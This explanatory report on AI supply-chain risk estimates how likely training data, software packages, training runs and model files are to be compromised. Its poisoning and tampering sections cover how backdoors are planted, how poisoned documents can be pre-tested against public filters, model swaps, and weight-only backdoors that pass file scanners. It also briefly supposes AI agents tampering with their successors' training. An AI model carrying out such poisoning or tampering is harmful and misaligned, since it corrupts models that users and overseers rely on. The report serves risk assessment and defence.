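If documents survive independently, the probability that at least 250 survive rises from almost zero to almost one as q rises from 0.2 to 0.3. At q = 0.2, the average number of survivors is 200, and the actual number will usually fall within about 25 of that, so reaching 250 is extremely unlikely. When the expected number of survivors is close to the threshold, a small error in q can therefore change the estimated probability greatly.

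The last column describes a filter that keeps or removes the whole batch together. The average number of documents that get through is still 200 at q = 0.2, but either all 1,000 get through or none do. The chance of success is 20%, at least 2,000 times as high as when documents are filtered independently.

Real filters fall somewhere in between. Some block whole websites, removing every document on them. Suppose the attacker puts 100 documents on each of ten sites, and each site has a 20% chance of surviving. The attack needs at least three sites to survive, and the chance of that is 32%. This is higher than the 20% chance when a single decision covers all the documents. With ten documents on each of 100 sites, the chance falls to 13%. A company can't tell which of these figures applies from the average survival rate alone, so it should check whether its filters remove documents individually,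 by site or by some shared feature of the text.

Uncertainty about q has a similar effect. If an analyst thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the chance of reaching 250 is about 50%, because reaching it is almost impossible at 0.1 and almost certain at 0.3. Putting the average of 0.2 into the formula would give less than 0.01%.

The attacker can also raise the chance. At q = 0.2, planting 1,500 independent documents instead of 1,000 raises it from below 0.01% to above 99.9%. Where developers publish their filtering tools, the attacker can test documents on them first and plant only those that pass.

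Suppose, for illustration, a 5% chance that somebody attacks the example system's dataset this year with 100 documents on each of ten sites. With the 32% chance of entry from above and a 90% chance that the model learns a simple backdoor, the chance that an attack happens and succeeds is 0.05 × 0.32 × 0.9, or 1.4%. If the documents survived independently, it would be less than 0.001%. For an agent backdoor that needs tens of thousands of documents, it would be practically zero in either case.

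### Raising the threshold

Besides keeping poisoned data out, a company can try to make its model harder to poison. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) proposes a way for engineers to measure how hard their own model is to poison. The engineers deliberately poison the training data with an easy backdoor, whose trigger covers 5–10% of each input, and increase the poisoned share until the model suddenly starts to learn the backdoor, at what the paper terms the resistance point. A real attacker would want a smaller and less obvious trigger, which should be harder to learn, so the resistance point should be lower than the share that attacker would need to poison.

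Engineers already try many training settings to find the most accurate model. *Mithridates* extends that search to look for settings that also resist poisoning, so the company needn't redesign its training process. The settings it found made models three to five times as resistant to several kinds of backdoor, with a small loss of accuracy. The later GPT-3.5-turbo result makes this plausible, since changing the learning rate alone changed the number of poisoned examples needed by a factor of 4.5.

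In a dataset of a million examples, a resistance point of 0.05% means 500 examples, and a threefold improvement would raise that to 1,500. Applying the same percentage to a much larger dataset would be unwise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested their method on models that sort images and text into categories, so it would need new tests before being relied on for a large language model.

The assumption that the easy backdoor is the easiest of all is based on experience, and a clever attack might break it. A certified defence avoids this weakness by formally proving that no set of poisoned examples below a certain size could have changed a particular answer.

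One way to get such a guarantee is to divide the training data into 1,000 groups, using a rule that looks only at each example's own content. The company trains a separate model on each group and lets the models vote. A poisoned example lands in only one group, so it can corrupt at most one model and change at most one vote. Moving one vote from the leading answer to the runner-up narrows the lead by two. If an attacker has added r poisoned examples, the result is therefore safe whenever

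votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > 2r

If 800 models label an email as safe and 200 label it as dangerous, the lead is 600, and no set of 299 poisoned examples could have reversed the result. The proof holds for any trigger and wording, whatever the attacker knows.

For the vote to tolerate 250 poisoned examples, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, so the company needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. Each one learns from about 0.2% of the data and will usually be less accurate than a single model trained on everything. The company must also run all of them for every answer. This is hardly practical for a language model, which chooses one token after another from a huge vocabulary.

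Other certified methods also require a lot of computation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov list one, RAB, which adds noise to the inputs and needs an ensemble of 1,000 models. By comparison, an uncertified defence that splits training into separate stages slows training by a factor of 3 to 12.

A guarantee of this kind sets the risk model's effect term to zero for the protected answer whenever the number of poisoned examples is within the limit. The benefit depends on whether the documents pass the filter independently. With a limit of 299, the guarantee removes practically all the risk from 1,000 documents that each have an independent 20% chance of getting in (q = 0.2). If the filter keeps or removes them all together, there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 get in, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

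### Poisoning outside the laboratory

In 2023, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote that there were no publicly known backdoor attacks on models in commercial use. The main claim to the contrary since then concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that a prompt mentioning Pliny's online name made the model ignore its safety rules, even without internet access. Pliny is known for publishing jailbreaks, prompts that get models to break their rules, and had posted them for more than 25 models in a public code repository. The article concludes that DeepSeek had trained on the repository and that this amounted to data poisoning.

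The evidence for this is weak. The article shows no training data and doesn't compare R1 with a similar model that hadn't seen the repository. The prompt also includes an explicit request for the model to "liberate" itself, which might have worked without any poisoning. Even if R1 did recognise the name, it could have learned about Pliny from news and social media. A simple check would have been to repeat the prompt many times with other names in place of Pliny's. One of the article's two authors also owns the repository, so the account isn't independent.

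*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) nevertheless states as fact that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", and gives this as evidence that such attacks are already happening. Its only source for the claim is the article by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator. A base rate estimated from incident counts should therefore treat the two as one report, and probably as an unconfirmed one.

The small number of known cases doesn't show that poisoning is rare, because a good backdoor leaves normal behaviour unchanged. In experiments by Hu, Hu and colleagues, poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. As an illustration, if 50 models in use had backdoors and each had an independent 2% chance of discovery, there would be a 36% chance that nobody had found any of them.

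## How is tampering with training or model files estimated from few recorded cases?

An attacker who can't poison the data or compromise a software package may still be able to tamper with the training process or the resulting model. In the example system, this route has an illustrative 1% annual chance of compromise. That figure is harder to check than those for the other two routes because there are few public records of tampered training runs, so most of the estimate has to come from judgement.

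### What an attacker could alter

An attacker with a stolen account may be able to change the training code, its settings, the checkpoints (which may sit in storage for weeks), or the final file that the company installs or publishes. An assessor should therefore count points of access rather than files, so that one account able to overwrite 1,000 checkpoints counts once. The assessor should also record how many people and automated jobs can change each item, how long it stays exposed, and whether a change leaves a record that somebody reads.

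The random numbers used in training are also a target for tampering, and one that is easy to overlook. Training uses them to split the data, order the examples, set the starting weights and temporarily switch off parts of the network. They come from a pseudorandom generator, a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) collects earlier attacks that interfere only with these random choices, so the data themselves could pass every inspection. Some of the attacks made a model less accurate on particular classes, and one planted a backdoor by changing the order of the training examples.

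Prabhu and colleagues examined 13 machine-learning libraries and found no common practice for seeding random number generators. PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system, JAX requires the user to supply one, and Keras uses a fixed piece of text by default. Some privacy tools use the clock, which is a poor choice when the random numbers are meant to hide private data, because a clock that counts microseconds has only ten million possible values in any ten-second window. As far as the researchers know, none of these libraries tests its generator with the standard statistical test suites.

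These findings concern the effect term of the chain, not how often anyone attempts such an attack. They also suggest counting the training runs for which the company recorded the seed and the random number generator. For those runs, it can later regenerate the random numbers and check that training used them.

### Malicious files on public model sites

The best counts are of published model files. Only some formats, including Python's pickle, can carry hidden code that runs when a user loads the model. *Models Are Codes* (2024) found that over 55% of the models on a copy of Hugging Face used pickle-based formats. Newer formats such as SafeTensors hold only weights and can't run code.

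Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three sites over six weeks in spring 2026. Their tool, ModelShield, loads each model in isolation, runs it and records the system calls it makes. It counts a model as malicious only if the model does something harmful, such as reading a password file and sending the contents elsewhere. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face.

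Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave the attacker remote control of the user's machine. It was on the site for three days and had 108 downloads before anyone detected it. The other gathered information about the machine and sent it out. The remaining 39 were probably tests or demonstrations.

Counting all 41 cases instead of only two changes the base rate twentyfold. If a company loaded 50 randomly chosen new uploads a year, its yearly chance of loading at least one malicious model would be 1.9% with all 41 counted and 0.1% with only the two. A rate estimated from two cases is also very uncertain. Even if the scan missed nothing, chance variation means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about one in 430,000 and one in 15,000.

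Few companies pick models at random, so a better base rate would weight each file by its downloads and separate well-known publishers from new accounts. At Hugging Face's rate, the 40,000 models on the other two sites would have included about 16 malicious ones, so finding none suggests a real difference. If only real-world malware is counted, the expected number is less than one, so finding none is unsurprising.

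Rates from different years are also hard to compare. *Models Are Codes* reported 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, a total given by Ali and Case. That is about one in 7,700, compared with one in 2,600 for Hugging Face in 2026. The danger may not have tripled, because the methods differed. *Models Are Codes* looked for suspicious code inside the files, whether or not it did anything when run. It also covered models uploaded over several years, and the site may already have removed some malicious ones, while Ali and Case scanned only new uploads.

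*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) uses a third definition, under which a model is malicious if it performs a dangerous operation, such as opening a network connection, without the user's knowledge. Harmless models also open network connections. According to Ali and Case, 84% of the models flagged by this method were false alarms.

They also compared several scanners on a published test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. The last column of the table below shows how many of the 41 malicious models from the large scan each tool detected.

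| Tool | Malicious test files detected | Harmless test files flagged | Share of the 41 detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 79 of 84 | 16 of 252 | 56% |
| Fickling | 2 of 84 | 252 of 252 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 82 of 84 | 91 of 252 | 93% |
| ModelShield | 47 of 84 | 0 of 252 | 100% |

ModelShield's 100% is automatic because the 41 models are the ones it found, so any it missed are absent from the comparison. On the test set it detected fewer malicious files than most of the others, largely because of how it defines malicious. Of the 37 files it missed, 16 only printed text, and four wrote harmless files with names like "YOUAREHACKED.txt". But nine were real misses, because they needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked.

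False alarms matter because malicious models are rare. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 6.3% of the harmless test files. At that rate, it would flag about 6,700 harmless models among 105,000, along with 23 of the 41 malicious ones. The true number of false alarms is probably different because the test files aren't a random sample of uploads, but the number of flagged models still can't be used as a count of attacks.

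A "Safe" label can also be wrong. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face labelled two malicious test files "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported their format. The same scanners marked harmless models as unsafe because the models contained a kind of layer that can hold code.

All these scans look for programs hidden in model files. An attacker who plants a backdoor by changing only the weights can publish the model in SafeTensors format and pass every scan. The counts therefore help estimate how likely a file is to be malicious, but they hardly help estimate the probability that a model has been tampered with.

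### Why few cases come to light

Intrusions into training itself rarely become public. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. Stolen tokens like those in the LiteLLM attack could let someone alter a model, but that attack targeted a software package.

As with data poisoning, a short list of cases doesn't show that tampering is rare. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* points out that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. It also notes that victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations and can't report what they haven't noticed.

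Suppose 1,000 companies train models for five years (5,000 company-years) and one case of tampering becomes public. If half of all cases become public, the estimated annual rate is 0.04% per company (1 / 5,000 / 0.5). If only one case in 100 becomes public, the estimate is 2%. The share of cases that becomes public therefore matters as much as the count, and it is harder to find out. The number of company-years would also be a guess in practice, because nobody keeps a register of everyone who trains models.

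### Backdoors and secret loyalties

*AI Integrity*, by Banerjee and Aarne, gives the fullest account of who might tamper with a model and how, concentrating on the most advanced systems. It distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from a general political bias, through backdoors, to what they call sophisticated secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty would act in the attacker's interests in many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time of writing could not do this but might soon be able to.

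Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoning the main method of tampering, and classify it by the access it requires. Anyone can try to poison the public text used in the first stage of training. Poisoning post-training data usually takes an insider because most of that data is private, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also check it less carefully. They are more concerned about a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one, than about crude changes to the weights. Random noise makes a model suddenly worse, which engineers can see when they compare checkpoints.

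An attacker with inside access may need far fewer poisoned documents than an outsider. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor and a filter removes 99.9% of those planted, an outsider needs to plant about 250,000. That would still be less than 0.0003% of the text for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. An insider who can read the filter's code might write documents that all pass, and would then need only about 250.

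Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely attackers. They rate insiders and terrorist groups "moderately likely" to try, though they expect terrorists to succeed less often. They single out executives among the insiders because executives can often override security controls. They add a fourth group, AI agents with their own goals, which might tamper with the training of their successors. An assessor who takes this threat seriously should count AI agents' accounts among those that can change the training code.

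They leave out ordinary criminals because corrupting a model earns little compared with ransomware or theft. This reasoning is plausible for secret loyalties but less so for malicious model files, since a file that steals passwords is as profitable as any other malware.

None of this gives a number for the attempt term. The only real case cited is the DeepSeek claim, and the evidence for it is weak. "Moderately likely" could mean 2% a year to one reader and 30% to another.

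### Which term each protection lowers

Signing a model file is meant to lower the chance of entry. The developer computes a checksum of the finished file and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the key can produce it. If someone swaps the model afterwards, the check fails. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend periodically comparing the running model with the approved one, since a swap can happen after installation.

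A signature doesn't reveal anything done before signing. Suppose, for illustration, that the example system's 1% consists of a 0.4% chance that someone replaces the finished file and a 0.6% chance that someone interferes earlier. Perfect signing would reduce the 1% only to 0.6%. Checksums are also of little use during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed value to compare them with. Similarly, Prabhu and colleagues point out that signing tools protect a software library from later changes, but not from its own developers' insecure design. An attacker who publishes a malicious model under a new name can also give it a valid signature.

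Provenance records show which data, code and settings went into a model, who changed them and when. They don't stop an attacker from getting in, but they can lower the effect term if someone examines them before release and discards a suspect model. They may also lower the attempt term by making an insider more likely to be caught. Finally, they shorten a compromise, which affects the chance that a model is compromised now.

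Complete training records are expensive to store. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving the weights at each training step but acknowledge that storage would be a major obstacle. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 20 million gigabytes. In practice a company would save only a small fraction of the steps, so an assessor should ask what could happen between two saved copies.

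Vetting staff and giving fewer people access lower the chance of an insider attempt, while requiring a second person's approval lowers the chance that it succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 engineers can each replace the model alone and each has a 0.1% annual chance of trying. The chance of an attempt is then about 1.2% a year, and halving the number of engineers with access halves it. If all 12 keep access but need a colleague's approval, and the colleague would collude or fail to notice 5% of the time, the annual chance that a bad change gets through falls to 0.06%. The benefit of the approval rule depends on that 5%, which is a guess. The rule also fails if one person uses two accounts, as happened in the LiteLLM attack.

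Banerjee and Aarne justify the protections they propose by explaining how they work, rather than by citing measured reductions in risk. They describe all four of their approaches (securing infrastructure, auditing data, auditing models and restricting models in use) as "significantly underdeveloped". Only the scanners have measured detection rates, and those vary widely with the test. For signing, provenance and insider controls, the size of the risk reduction also has to come from judgement.

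### Turning judgement into numbers

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning specialists' judgement into probabilities. Other industries have used it for decades where accidents are too rare to count. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has developed a detailed version for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

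Those nine models estimate the financial harm that criminals and governments could do to others with AI. They don't estimate the chance that an AI system is itself compromised, so only their method applies to the example system, not their numbers.

An analyst first chooses scenarios, each with a specific attacker, target and type of attack. SaferAI narrowed 560 combinations to nine by keeping those that were realistic, common in the past and likely to be affected by AI. It then divided each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. An analyst estimating only the probability of compromise can leave out the damage.

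The chance that an attack succeeds can be estimated by dividing the attack into a chain of steps. According to Murray and colleagues, short steps are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most. But a list of specific ways into a network will miss some, whereas an estimate of whether an attacker would get in at all can draw on general experience of intrusions. Murray and colleagues advise leaving a broad step whole when past data exist only for that step.

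In SaferAI's procedure, each expert first works alone, giving a best guess and a range for every factor. The experts then discuss their reasons in a meeting led by experienced forecasters, and afterwards revise their figures privately. Working alone first makes it less likely that everyone will follow the most confident speaker.

A Bayesian network combines the factors. Besides AND and OR nodes, SaferAI uses a CHOICE node when trying one method rules out the others, for example because it would alert the defenders. If two methods work 60% and 30% of the time and attackers choose each equally often, a CHOICE node gives a 45% chance of success, while an OR node would give 72%. Murray and colleagues leave out the term that usually represents routes nobody thought of, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Monte Carlo sampling then carries the experts' ranges through to the total.

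For the example system, one scenario might be an outsider who steals an engineer's account and replaces a checkpoint. Suppose an expert gives these best guesses, which are illustrative:

| Factor | Best guess |
|---|---|
| Attempts on this company per year | 2 |
| The attacker gets an engineer's account | 20% |
| The account gives access to the stored checkpoints | 25% |
| The attacker replaces one without being stopped | 20% |
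| The company goes on to use the altered model | 50% |

Each percentage assumes that the previous step succeeded. The expected number of successes per year is 2 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the chance of at least one is about 1%.

The expert could be wrong by a factor of two on each line. The true chance is 27% if every guess is half what it should be, and 0.03% if every guess is double. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but one person's errors are often in the same direction. An expert who is fairly accurate at every step can therefore still be wrong about the total by a factor of ten or more.

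Errors in the structure are harder to see than errors in the numbers. Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by falsifying three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test was small and the field has plenty of past cases. A reviewer with few recorded cases of tampered training runs for comparison would find a false number much harder to spot.

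### Human and simulated experts

Elicitation takes a lot of people's time. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants considered specialists the most valid source of estimates, but a scarce one. The participants saw professional forecasters as a partial substitute and language models simulating experts as a third option.

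SaferAI tried the third option with Claude Sonnet 4.5, giving it five invented professional backgrounds. On the scenario that the nine specialists had assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk sometimes differed more than tenfold. This isn't surprising, because the factors are multiplied together. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 37 times smaller (1 / 0.3³).

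The simulated experts agreed with people about the chance that a step succeeds, but disagreed with them about how many attackers there are and how often they try. This is unfortunate for estimating compromise because those two quantities make up the attempt term, for which records are also the weakest.

The human experts were not a reliable standard either. One gave an estimate that was one third of the starting value they had been told to build on, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts who disagreed with the group should generally have given wider ranges. Some did, but for others the width of the range was almost unrelated to how far their estimates were from everyone else's.

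Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more thoroughly. They first used questions with known answers, asking the panels to predict how well an AI agent had done on a set of hacking tasks from other agents' scores. The predictions of two leading 2025 models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by only about five or six percentage points on average. But predicting a score from a table of similar scores is much easier than estimating how often someone tampers with a training run, for which no such table exists.

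They then repeated an earlier SaferAI study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). It asked two panels of specialists to estimate the chance that a criminal group succeeds in developing and deploying malware with help from AI models of varying ability. The two panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. GPT-5.1 was closer to the first panel than the second panel was, but this reflects the specialists' disagreement as much as the model's ability. With a gap of 16.6 points, at least one panel must have been wrong by 8.3 points or more on average.

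Simulated experts also tend to understate uncertainty. In the tests with known answers, their ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Giving one model several professional backgrounds adds little variety. In another of the studies that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, first-round answers differed by 2.4 points between backgrounds on the same model and by 4.8 points between models with the same background. After the simulated experts shared their reasons, the difference between backgrounds fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five, and a different model is a better source of a second opinion than another persona.

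The most practical lesson is that a question should specify which cases it covers. One briefing said that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that the ransom is $550,000 when they do, then asked about the size of the ransom. Most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the average over all victims, instead of $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. The same mistake is easy to make with compromise, because "the chance that an attacker replaces a checkpoint" could mean the chance in a year (2% in the example above) or the chance once an attacker has an account (5%).

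### How much the 1% matters

Judgement of this quality can't distinguish 1% from 2%. For the example system's training process, a range from 0.1% to 10% seems more reasonable. The table shows how the chance of at least one compromise in a year varies across this range, with the chance for the data kept at 2%. The last column uses a lower chance for each of the 200 packages, since 0.1% may well be too high. All the inputs are illustrative.

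| Training process | Total, packages at 0.1% each | Total, packages at 0.01% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.9% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 20.6% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 27.8% | 13.5% |

Multiplying the training input by 100 raises the total by only eight percentage points with the original packages, because those packages contribute so much. With safer packages, it more than triples the total. The value of asking specialists about the training process therefore depends partly on how well the company knows its software.

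If three experts gave 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and the company trusted them equally, it should use their average, 3.7%, because the total probability rises linearly with this input. The total would then be 22.7% with the original packages and 7.5% with the safer ones. Using the median, 1%, would make the total too low. Most of the average comes from the 10% estimate, so before using the average, the company should find out what that expert knows that the others don't.

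## What changes when compromises share a cause?

The 20.6% chance of at least one compromise in the example system assumes that its 202 components are compromised independently, but real attacks often link components. In the LiteLLM attack of October 2026, one stolen token led the attacker to two engineers' tokens, and with these the attacker defeated a rule that one engineer must approve another's release. The theft was a common cause, a single event that compromises several components or defeats several checks. In the attack trees with a stolen password, ignoring the common cause made one estimate too high and the other too low.

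### Limits that need no assumption about dependence

Some limits hold however the components are related. The chance of at least one compromise can't be lower than the chance for the riskiest component, because a compromise of that component is enough. The upper limit is the sum of all the chances:

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

With the illustrative inputs for the example system, the total probability would be as low as 2% if packages and the training process were compromised only in years when the data was too. It would be as high as 23% if no two components were ever compromised in the same year, which could happen if a single attacker had time for only one attack.

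The chance that several things all happen has similar limits. It can't be higher than the smallest individual chance. Suppose a company runs two checks on every model file, and each misses 10% of malicious files. Together they miss 1% if they are independent, but they could miss as many as 10% if both miss the same files, or none if each catches everything the other misses.

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) describes methods for calculating risk when dependence is partly or wholly unknown. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which concerns systems made of several AI agents, argues that limits with no assumption about dependence are too weak to be useful. That is true of the two checks, where the upper limit is ten times the independent estimate, but less true of the example system, where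 it is only 2.4 percentage points higher. A company that could accept a 23% risk would not need to study dependence before deciding.

### Fewer bad years, but worse ones

If each component's chance of being compromised stays the same, a common cause lowers the chance that at least one of them is compromised, although newcomers often expect it to raise that chance.

Suppose two packages each have a 10% chance of compromise. Among 1,000 companies that use both, 100 suffer a compromise of the first and 100 a compromise of the second. If the two are independent, 10 companies suffer both, so 190 suffer at least one. If a common cause raises the number suffering both to 40, only 160 suffer at least one. The number of compromises is still 200, but they affect fewer companies.

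In general,

P(both) = p₁p₂ + C

P(at least one) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ − C

where C is the covariance, which measures how much more often the two events happen together than independence would predict. Here C is 3%. The same C raises one probability and lowers the other.

For more than two components, the usual condition is association, a strong form of positive dependence. *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) studies this condition. Roughly, components are associated if any two measures of the system's health that improve when individual components improve also tend to rise and fall together. In a University of Oslo course on reliability, Huseby and Dahl prove that wrongly assuming independence between associated components underestimates the reliability of a series system, which works only if every component works. The example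 system is a series system because one compromised component is enough to compromise it. The 20.6% probability of compromise is therefore too high if the components are associated and the individual inputs are right.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to put a number on this. The beta-factor model divides each component's chance of failure, Q, into two parts. A fraction β of it comes from a common cause that makes every component in the group fail together, and the rest comes from independent failures:

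Q = βQ + (1 − β)Q

Suppose the common cause in the example system is an attack on the index that distributes all 200 packages. In the table, each package's annual chance of compromise stays at 0.1% and only β changes. All the inputs are illustrative.

| β for the packages | At least one compromise in the system | Ten or more packages compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6% | practically zero |
| 10% | 19.0% | 0.01% |
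| 50% | 12.3% | 0.05% |
| 100% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

The expected number of compromised packages is 0.2 a year in every row. A company that could easily replace one compromised package might not cope with 200 at once, so it may care more about the last column than the middle one.

The total falls only because each package's 0.1% already includes the risk of an attack on the index. If an analyst estimated the 0.1% only from attacks on individual packages, adding a separate 0.5% chance of an attack on the index would raise the total from 20.6% to 21.0%. An analyst should therefore check which causes the original estimate covered before using the model.

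### Checks that miss the same files

With layered defences the effect is reversed, because the attacker has to get past every layer. If two checks each miss a fraction Q of malicious files, the beta-factor model gives

P(both miss) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose Q is 10% and a fifth of each check's misses share a cause, such as a file format that neither tool can read. Of 1,000 malicious files, each check misses 100. Both miss the same 20 because of the format, and about six more by coincidence (1,000 × 0.08²). Both checks therefore miss about 2.6% of the files, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

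The difference grows as the company adds checks:

| Number of checks, each missing 10% | Independent | β = 5% | β = 20% | Identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 10% |

If β is 20%, adding more checks cannot lower the total below 2%, because every check misses the files in that format. Replacing one of two checks with one less similar to the other, so that β falls to 5%, lowers the total more than adding a hundred similar checks.

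The 2% floor depends on the model's assumption that a common cause defeats every check. Suppose instead that 38% of malicious files are hard to detect, and that each check independently misses 26% of those but none of the easy ones. Each check again misses about 10% of all files, and two checks together miss about 2.6%. A third check lowers the share missed to 0.7%, and a fourth lowers it to 0.2%. Testing only two checks can't distinguish this case from the earlier one, although a third check helps far more here.

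Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, set several mathematical models of equipment failure to have the same β for any pair of components, then applied them to systems with 30 components. With β at 20%, the average number of components lost in the first failure ranged from 1.24 to 6.0 across the models. In the model with the lowest average, most failures affect one component and a rare shock destroys everything. In the model with the highest, every failure comes from a shock that gives each component a 20% chance of failing. More data on pairs would not show which model is right. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* makes the related point that certificates of reliability can be wrong if they rely on a fitted model of dependence, however much data is used to fit it.

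### Choosing a value for β

The beta-factor model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. According to Lagos and Ávila, β is usually about 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher for components that share an environment, design or maintenance. They describe equipment with a β of 20% as "poorly separated". These figures are for equipment that breaks by accident, so they are at best a starting point for security checks.

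Even for equipment, β is hard to measure. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers usually know a lot about how often a single component fails, but very little about how often several fail together. It uses the more detailed alpha-factor model, which has a separate number for the share of failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. This avoids assuming that a common cause makes the whole group fail, but it requires even more data on rare events.

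Nuclear engineers often have to estimate β from a system's design. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, a 2022 paper on digital control systems in nuclear plants, distinguishes the cause of a failure from the coupling factor that lets that cause affect several components. In the LiteLLM attack, the cause was a stolen token and the coupling factor was an automated build system that held both engineers' tokens. The paper describes "partial beta" methods, which score qualitative features of a system and add or multiply the scores to get an overall β. A component can also belong to several groups, each with its own β. In the example system, one group might be the packages that a single account can publish, and another the programs that run on the same build server.

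Putting too many components into one group causes the opposite error. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, warns in a report that uncertainty about how to model common causes can lead analysts to overestimate them, which could affect safety decisions. All 200 dependencies in the example system come from the same index, but attacks on that index may not account for most of their risk. Neither of LiteLLM's two compromises in 2026 involved an attack on PyPI itself.

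The most direct evidence of whether security checks fail together would be a list of the malicious files that each check missed. In Ali and Case's comparison of scanners, ModelScan missed nine of 84 malicious test files and PickleScan missed five. If the misses were independent, the expected overlap would be about half a file, but the actual overlap could be anywhere from zero to five. Even with the full list, 84 files would be too few to settle whether the scanners fail independently. If two checks jointly miss 2.6% of malicious files, there is an 11% chance that a test on 84 files would show no joint misses.

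### From one system to many

The same arithmetic applies to companies that share a supplier. Suppose that 1,000 companies each have a 1% annual chance of compromise. If the compromises are independent, about 10 companies are compromised in a typical year and almost never more than 25. If half of each company's risk comes from a vendor they all use, about five are compromised in most years, but about once in 200 years all 1,000 are. Each company's own probability is still about 1%, so the difference appears only in an estimate that covers many companies, such as an insurer's or a regulator's.

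This example assumes that a compromise of the vendor always compromises its customers. *Propagation Model for SSC attacks* (Grgic, Maksimovic and Laskov, 2026) divides the spread of a vulnerability through a software supply chain into four stages, which help show when this assumption is reasonable. First, the customer's software includes the vulnerable package. Second, it includes the vulnerable code within that package. Third, the program can reach that code when it runs. Fourth, an attacker can get input to that code.

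Grgic and colleagues tested the stages on the logging flaw Log4Shell, using old versions of three projects that included it: the search engine Solr, a test module from the web framework Spring Boot, and Ghidra, a tool for analysing programs. They ran four tools that list a program's packages or check them for known vulnerabilities. These tools could confirm the first stage and sometimes gave evidence for the second, but the researchers mostly had to confirm the second by opening the package files themselves. None of the four could test the last two stages, so the researchers used programs that analyse source code instead.

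| Stage | Solr | Spring Boot | Ghidra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package present | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerable code present | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct call to the vulnerable code | None found | None found | None found |
| Outside input may reach the log | Yes, from a web request | None found | Possibly, from a file path |

The third row is weak evidence of safety. An attacker exploits Log4Shell by getting a program to log a specially written string, which the logging package passes to the vulnerable code. The program never needs to call that code directly, but Grgic and colleagues searched only for direct calls. The fourth row is more informative. In Solr, text from a web request could reach a log message, while the Spring Boot module logged only the words "Hello World". Even the Solr result shows only a possible path, because the company would also need to have detailed logging switched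 on.

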